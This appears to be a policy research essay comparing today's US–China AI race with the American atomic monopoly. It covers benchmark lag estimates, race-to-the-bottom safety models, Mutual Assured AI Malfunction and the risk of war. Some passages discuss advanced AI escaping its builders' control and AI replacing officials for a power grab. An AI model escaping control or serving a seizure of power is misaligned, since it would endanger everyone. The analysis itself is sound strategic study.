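| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | General index |
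| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 behind American models | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks in five fields |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 months on average | General index |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 to 7 months | Hacking |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, behind closed ones | 6 to 7 months | Hacking |

The size of the lag depends partly on how one defines it. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so progress comes in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to deal with this: count from the leading model just above the follower's score, count from the one just below it, or draw a smooth line through the leaders' scores.

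The choice can make a large difference. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten that score five months earlier, with 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had come close more than eight months before Kimi K2.6, with 150.0. Epoch's May estimate is similarly ambiguous. It gave a lag of four months and a gap of eight points, but Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take about seven months.

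AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the second result less weight because it had only a few such simulations. Through most of 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the unusually large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Those jumps may explain Epoch's longer October figure, though Epoch uses different tests.

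News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the gap was 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That estimate relies on one set of tests, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. When two models both get most of the questions right, their scores can be close even if they differ greatly on harder work.

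In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that a new Chinese model had "all but erased" the American lead, and cited its high ranking in tests of one kind of web programming. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the Chinese lag could instead grow to nine months, from between three and six, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia and American companies had improved their defences against distillation. This forecast is a guess in the trade press, so it deserves less weight than the tests.

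All these estimates use models that outsiders can test. If an American company keeps its best model to itself, the real lead could be longer than any of the estimates.

No one seems to know how long a lead needs to be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the US needs to be, and getting no clear answer. She quotes a September essay in which Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, and should keep their lead as large as possible. She infers from American policy that the unspoken answer is "the larger, the better".

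### If AI speeds up AI research

AI can help build better AI, whereas an atomic bomb helps people design a better one only through what they learn from testing it. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do some of the research that produces their successors, and those successors then do that research better. A short lead would matter much more in those conditions.

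If the leader is six months ahead and models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the lead is 7 points. Now suppose that models above a certain level make research four times as fast. The leader reaches that level first and gains 28 points in the six months before the follower gets there. That is about the distance between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The follower then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but the gap is now 28 points instead of 7. The fourfold speed-up is an invented figure, and the example assumes that the follower cannot steal or distil the leader's models.

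The evidence from 2026 that this has begun is mixed. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed humans at most tasks. However, the survey only records expectations, and AI does not yet outperform humans at most tasks.

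The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a steady rate since September 2024, which is evidence against a speed-up so far. Models that reason at length before answering have improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6, so the faster pace seems to come more from a new kind of model than from AI doing research. A steady rise in the score does not rule out acceleration, because a point near the top of the index may represent more real ability than a point lower down.

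The leaders also do not seem to have widened their advantage in early 2026. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, is just under 8 points ahead of that month's DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, is also just under 8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Five months is too short to settle the question, and Chinese companies can use AI in their own research too. If the gap has grown since then, the restrictions on chips and distillation could explain it.

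Even a large speed-up in research might take a while to change the balance of power. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite point out that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production before anyone can use them.

### What outsiders can see

The American atomic monopoly ended on an exact date, with the first Soviet test in 1949, and American aircraft picked up dust from the explosion within days. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, doubts that a similarly clear event will mark the arrival of superintelligence. AI improves gradually, and even the people who build a superintelligent system may need time to agree on what they have. Radioactive dust is much harder to dispute than a benchmark score, yet some senior American officials doubted the evidence of the Soviet test until they saw more intelligence.

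Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI as they can count aircraft or missiles. Two governments might therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war.

A lead in AI differs from the atomic monopoly, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. The American military advantage also grew gradually after 1945, along with the stockpile of bombs and the aircraft to deliver them, and outsiders could not see much of that growth either.

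A hidden lead also has little value as a deterrent. A government with secret superintelligence would have to reveal some of what it could do before anyone feared it, and its rival might then speed up its own program, as Stalin did with the Soviet bomb program after Hiroshima.

It is also hard to tell when a crash programme could succeed. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that money speeds up research only after scientists have divided a problem into parts that many teams can work on at once. Levin and Maas think that even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935. By 1942 scientists knew enough to divide up the work. Governments can misjudge when a field has reached that stage. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year on what people would now call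 AGI, long before anyone knew how to build it.

A project that took the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project at its peak would have cost about $80 billion a year in 2020. Levin and Maas expected only a few rich governments to be able to afford one. They doubted that such a project could yet achieve AGI, partly because no AI laboratory had attracted even several billion dollars a year. That reason no longer holds. Caixin Global puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, although much of that money is not for AGI. Investors may be wrong about how close AGI is, but private companies can raise money on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

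### Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so an American lead in AI would be decisive against them only if it could neutralise those weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways some analysts fear this could happen. AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them, or it might make possible a missile defence that nothing could get through. According to the Modern War Institute, advanced AI might learn to detect the slight temperature changes and wakes that submarines leave in the sea.

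James Fearon, whose work on preventive war came up earlier, disagrees. According to Rendall and colleagues, his chapter in a 2025 RAND volume argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The Modern War Institute suggests, for example, that a defender could use underwater drones to imitate missile submarines and AI to insert false images into an enemy's satellite pictures. Russia and Ukraine already use decoys that look like real equipment to the eye, to radar and to heat sensors.

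The attacker would also need to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 100 hidden missiles, and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that no missile survives is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each. If a missile defence also stopped nine out of ten surviving missiles, the chance that nothing got through would rise from 37 to about 90 per cent. Few governments would accept the remaining risk, about 10 per cent, of losing a city.

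However, the chances of stopping each missile might not be independent. A single breakthrough, such as a way to disable the enemy's command system, could stop every missile at once. The argument that AI would be decisive depends on something like this being possible.

Rendall and colleagues also quote Fearon asking how anyone can "constructively define" superintelligence if nobody can yet conceive of it. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their answer is fair but gives no reason to expect a disarming attack to work. Fearon's argument seems strong if the defender's AI is only slightly worse than the attacker's. It would be much weaker if AI sped up research so much that a six-month lag amounted to several years of progress.

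Disarming China would put the United States in roughly its 1948 position, but with far more weapons and much better ways to deliver them. An American president who wanted concessions would still have to be willing to kill millions of people, or persuade China that he was.

### Being first and being widespread

Most of what AI might do for a country depends on people using it, whereas the bomb was useful without spreading through the American economy. The Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding among scholars who compare AI with electricity and the internet. Such technologies have taken years or decades to spread, and a country's ability to adopt them widely has often mattered more than its ability to invent them. If AI follows that pattern, a few months' lead in building the best model will matter little compared with the years that firms and governments need to reorganise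 their work around it.

Price then becomes important, and some Chinese models are very cheap. AISI put the cost of one long hacking test at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. The difference is smaller when the American model is also cheap. On seven benchmarks, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost anywhere from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than GPT-5.4 mini.

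Which country leads also depends on the measure. According to Caixin Global's account of the AI Index, the United States is ahead in top models and private investment, while China is ahead in robots and research papers. Qian warns against treating Chinese strengths like these as signs that China is about to overtake the United States. She argues that many of them have little to do with building the best models, and that people often mistake ambitions for achievements.

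Ding's argument is persuasive about economic power, which builds up slowly. It applies less well to AI as a weapon, because a small team could attack another country's computer networks even if hardly any firms in its own country used AI. A country that is behind in AI can still do serious damage, whereas a country that was behind during the atomic monopoly had no bomb. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Epoch had just estimated that the model was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

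### Private owners

The government started and ran the Manhattan Project and controlled the technology afterwards. Mint argues that this makes it the polar opposite of today's AI development. The case that the right country had the bomb first relied heavily on what Truman and Congress did with it. The companies that lead in AI face different pressures from those on a government, so Truman's restraint is little evidence of how they will behave.

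One of those pressures is competition at home. By the end of April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score in Epoch AI's data, at 159.4, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 2.7 points behind. At 14 points a year, that gap equals a little over two months of progress, and it is within the margin of error. OpenAI's lead over Google was much smaller than its lead over any Chinese company. If OpenAI had paused for six months out of caution, the United States would probably have stayed ahead of China, but OpenAI would probably have lost its lead to an American competitor.

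AI companies also sell access to their models, which gives rivals something to copy. Soviet scientists could read about the bomb and study stolen designs, but they had no access to a working American bomb.

Divided ownership also has an advantage, because several companies can check one another and none of them commands an army. A government that took them all over could control the lead more tightly, as Truman controlled the bomb, but it would also remove that check.

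The history is least helpful for judging whether the holder of a lead in AI would use it against its own people, because the bomb was almost useless for that. Anyone who wanted to seize power in the 1940s would have needed soldiers, police and officials, who might have refused to obey. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle for a president or the head of a company. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests.

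### Which findings transfer

| Finding about the atomic monopoly | For AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large, concentrated effort can create a lead | Transfers | Private companies have already created one |
| A determined rival can catch up quickly | Transfers so far | Chinese models are months behind, but faster AI research could make those months count for more |
| Proof that a technology works helps rivals | Transfers | Rivals can also use and distil the leader's models |
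| Control of raw materials slows a rival | Transfers in part | Chips are scarce, but anyone with enough of them can run a copied model |
| A country that is behind has no weapon at all | Fails | Models several months behind can still do serious harm |
| A visible event shows that the monopoly has ended | Fails | AI improves gradually, and companies can keep models secret |
| One government decides how to use the lead | Fails | Several competing companies hold it |
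| The holder could not use the weapon to take power at home | Fails | AI could replace people whose cooperation a dictator needs |
| The lead won few concessions from the main rival | Unknown | It depends on whether AI can overcome nuclear deterrence |
| The lead made the rival more careful in a crisis | Unknown | The rival may not know how far behind it is |
| The holder did not attack while it was ahead | Unknown | The owners, their incentives and the weapon are all different |

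## What a race for AI does to safety and to the risk of attack

An atomic bomb endangered its targets, but its owner could store it without fearing that it would act on its own. Advanced AI might also escape its builders' control, so a country could win the race and still suffer the same disaster as the loser. The Manhattan Project faced one danger of this kind in 1942, when some of its physicists wondered whether an atomic explosion could set the air on fire.

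### The check on the atmosphere

Edward Teller raised the question that summer in Berkeley, California, with a group of perhaps eight physicists. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for more nitrogen to fuse, the fire would spread around the world.

Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Ord quotes Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men still decided to continue and estimate the risk as they went, because they feared a German bomb.

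Hans Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to fuse. In an interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe called the whole idea "absolute nonsense" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer had soon accepted his answer. The physicist Emil Konopinski later did a more detailed calculation at Los Alamos. Hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it, so the fire would go out.

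Bethe was certain that the Trinity test would not ignite the atmosphere. He worried only that a part he had helped design might fail, while Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would burn. Compton was less sure, and Bethe said Compton had never seen the calculations. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of a fire. Nautilus gives Compton's limit as three in a million, which is nine times as high as Buck's figure. These conflicting accounts make the figure poor evidence of how large anyone thought the risk was.

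Bethe was right, but nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In a 1946 report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin said only that no spreading reaction was "likely to be started". They called for more work because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence was thin. In the early 1950s, the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to make the measurements (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). For security reasons, the experimenters were not told directly why the measurements were needed. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

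Ord is less satisfied with the check than Bethe was. Secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the scientists had a patriotic reason to want a reassuring answer. Los Alamos also made a serious mistake in a similar later calculation, for the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Its scientists assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the other form, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

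Even if a calculation finds no danger, the risk is at least the chance that the calculation is wrong and the danger is real. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 1 per cent chance of a major error, and a one in a thousand chance that such an error concealed a real danger. The risk would then have been one in 100,000, about three times the figure that Buck reported. This is why Ord thinks a second team should have studied the problem independently and a third group should have argued against going ahead. He also doubts that one country, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone.

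Safety checks by the Americans could not protect anyone from a careless German test. Speer recalled that Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether a chain reaction could be kept under control.

The physicists could reduce their question to whether air would lose energy faster than it gained it, but nobody has a comparable calculation for advanced AI. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that researchers are on course to build superintelligence with little or no understanding of how it works. The two expect it to escape human control by default. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to prepare an international halt, and their view is among the most pessimistic. But even a much smaller risk than they expect would be thousands of times larger than the one that troubled Compton.

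### How much safety a lead buys

Aschenbrenner hoped that a clear American lead would leave time to make AI safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that can test this hope. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
- Safety slows a team down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
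- The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety.
- A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity. At 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − d, and it then gets about s − d. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The follower will therefore cut its safety and win whenever s is greater than d/e. To stay in front, the leader can choose safety of at most d/e, and it never needs more than 1.

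| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% |

With an advantage of 0.5, the leader could take half of all possible precautions and still tie with a follower that took none. In this model, a lead adds little safety unless it is large. But halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead, so a government that widens its lead by making its rival more hostile could end up no safer.

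*Racing to the precipice* also reports that adding teams can increase the danger, mainly because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average gap between two teams is a third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67 per cent. With five teams, the average gap between the best two is a sixth and the average chance is about 83 per cent.

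The model's most surprising result is that knowledge can also increase the danger. If the two teams in the last example knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50 per cent instead of 67. A follower that knows it is just behind can work out how much safety it must give up to win, and the leader has to respond. A team that knows nothing would improve its odds only a little by cutting safety by the same amount.

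This result depends on the assumption that the slightest advantage decides the race. If a small advantage only improved a team's odds, teams that discovered they were far apart might feel less pressure. The model also deals with what teams know about each other's capabilities, not their precautions. Inspectors who could confirm that a rival was taking precautions might reduce the danger, but the model doesn't include inspectors or agreements.

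The model's most important assumption is that safety always slows development. It therefore applies only to precautions that do, such as months of testing before release, and not to safety methods that also make AI more useful, which a company in a race has every reason to adopt. Its percentages come from reasoning, not data, so they don't measure the actual chance of a disaster.

### When safety research backfires

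Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when a country would use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two countries in their model are only moderately hostile, or the lagging one is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. The worry is that a capable and very hostile country might take the risk while it is still behind.

Safety research can raise the total risk if it leads such a country to stop waiting. Suppose the country would gain 10 points by using the technology early and lose 50 in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 15 points, which is more than the gain, so the country waits and there is no risk. If research cuts the chance to 15 per cent, the expected loss falls to 7.5 points, so the country goes ahead and the total risk rises from zero to 15 per cent.

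Safety research can increase the risk only if it makes the technology safe enough that a country that was holding off decides to use it, but leaves it still quite dangerous. If the country was going to use it anyway, the same research would halve the risk. This matters for Rendall and colleagues' proposal that the United States share its safety research with China. Chinese companies already release powerful models within months of American ones, so at present sharing seems more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it. That could change if China were holding back from something much more dangerous.

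### Sabotage as a deterrent

In these models, a team that is behind can only accept defeat or take more risks. A government that is behind could also attack the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of such an attack might keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side dares to use nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate with its own.

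A country's attempt to gain lasting dominance through AI would trigger sabotage by its rivals. They would have reason to fear that the country might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to impose its will on them. They could secretly corrupt the model's training, attack the data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A government that expected this response would see no point in making the attempt.

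For the threat to work, each side must be able to see what the other is building. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to spy on each other's data centres and to make their own more transparent. They also want each side to explain in advance which acts would bring which response, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They think sabotage is fairly easy and that the major powers already face this threat from one another.

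MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Under MAD, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack, and everyone can tell when a city has been destroyed. MAIM requires a government to act before the dangerous system exists, based on its judgement of what its rival is trying to do. That judgement is difficult because AI improves gradually, and a data centre that trains a commercial model could also train a superintelligent one. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds among the problems that have no clean technical solution.

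Sabotage also usually just delays an AI program. A country can replace its computers and start training again, perhaps underground, and it may retaliate. Its rival would then have to keep attacking, and the risk of war would grow each time.

Barnett and Scher call a similar arrangement "Threat of Sabotage" and doubt that it would be stable. Security at an AI project would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to watch the work and damage it. They think today's projects are probably visible and vulnerable, because training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips. A training method that needs fewer chips could change that. They rate the risk of war as high both under this arrangement and in an American race for dominance. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower under this arrangement than in the race, because development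 would be slower.

Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and David Abecassis raise a more basic doubt, that powerful governments may lack the foresight to act in time. AI Frontiers replies that national security officials will understand the stakes, and that even a country's allies would be alarmed if that country let AI systems design their successors with hardly any human supervision.

The events of the 1940s support the doubters. Stalin hesitated until Hiroshima despite his spies' reports, and American analysts explained away good evidence of Soviet progress. AI is a much more public subject than fission was in 1943, so governments are less likely to miss it altogether, but they could still easily misjudge how close a rival is.

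MAIM works only if a government recognises the danger, sees the project in time, is able to stop it, and is willing to risk retaliation. If each of these had a 70 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be only 24 per cent. Even a 24 per cent chance of losing a very expensive project might deter a cautious government, but it would be less likely to deter one that expected to lose everything by coming second.

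### Whether a rival would attack

Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that proponents of MAIM predict great powers will make such attacks. The historical evidence for that prediction is mixed. The Allies repeatedly attacked the plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, but they were already at war. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

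In the 1940s the country with the lead debated a preventive war. In a race for AI, the country that is behind has the stronger motive to attack because, as Fearon explained, a country may prefer to fight before its position gets worse. It might be able to erase a lead of a few months by destroying enough chips and power stations, without winning a war in the ordinary sense.

Katzke and Futerman think a country could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, it keeps the work secret, or its rivals believe they can still win. They think a project that large would be almost impossible to keep secret. A nuclear-armed rival might hope that a limited attack, by hackers or with conventional weapons, would not bring nuclear retaliation. It could be wrong, but it might still prefer that risk to permanent American dominance.

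Their argument poses a problem for anyone who wants a large lead for the sake of safety. A large lead gives the leader room to be careful, but it also makes an attack more tempting, because the follower can see that it cannot win by racing. A close race reduces that temptation but leaves the leader no room for caution. A large lead can bring both safety and peace only if the follower believes that losing would be tolerable.

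The Lowy Institute has published a bleaker argument, that both governments are in a "suicide region" where they know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. On this view, each would release an unfinished system to forestall its rival, and would be rational to ignore the risk of extinction. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this requires an enmity of 1 or very close to it, meaning that each government thinks losing is about as bad as extinction. Compton, at least as he later told it, thought even a Nazi victory would be better than burning the atmosphere. Most governments would probably agree with him if they believed the danger was real. The greater risk is that they will not believe it, because the evidence is uncertain and they want to win.

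Sarah Kreps is among the specialists who think that developing AI faster could make the world more stable, in her view by bringing more clarity. Her paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House and RAND that considers whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the uncertain period before AGI arrives. Shortening that period would give governments less time to miscalculate, but it would also give researchers less time to learn how to control what they were building.

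Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of being disarmed could be dangerous even if superintelligence could never disarm a nuclear power. A government that believed it might lose its missiles would be quicker to use them in a crisis. A country falling behind might also let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

### When a lead would help

A lead helps most when it is large enough to allow real caution, when rivals cannot steal or destroy it, and when its owner uses the time to be careful.

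A company's lead should be measured against its nearest competitor, which for OpenAI in April 2026 was Google and not a Chinese company. American companies may be less hostile to one another than the American and Chinese governments are, which would help, and they could agree to slow down together. Even a six-month lead might be too short. Six months would have been enough for Bethe's first calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but the measurements that confirmed it came about a decade later.

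Better security protects a lead from theft, but a frightened rival that cannot see into a project may assume the worst.

The evidence from 2026 on how a leader would use the time its lead gave it is mixed. Amodei's call for a slower pace and his promise to admit outside auditors suggest caution, though he also wanted democracies to keep their lead. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August that the United States needed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has said it is determined to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

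The companies' promises deserve some weight, because auditors with permanent access could reveal whether a company was cutting corners. But the promises are weak evidence of what a national project would do. Aschenbrenner's plan would give the lead to the government, and in 2026 the American government was talking much more about winning the race than about using a lead to slow down.
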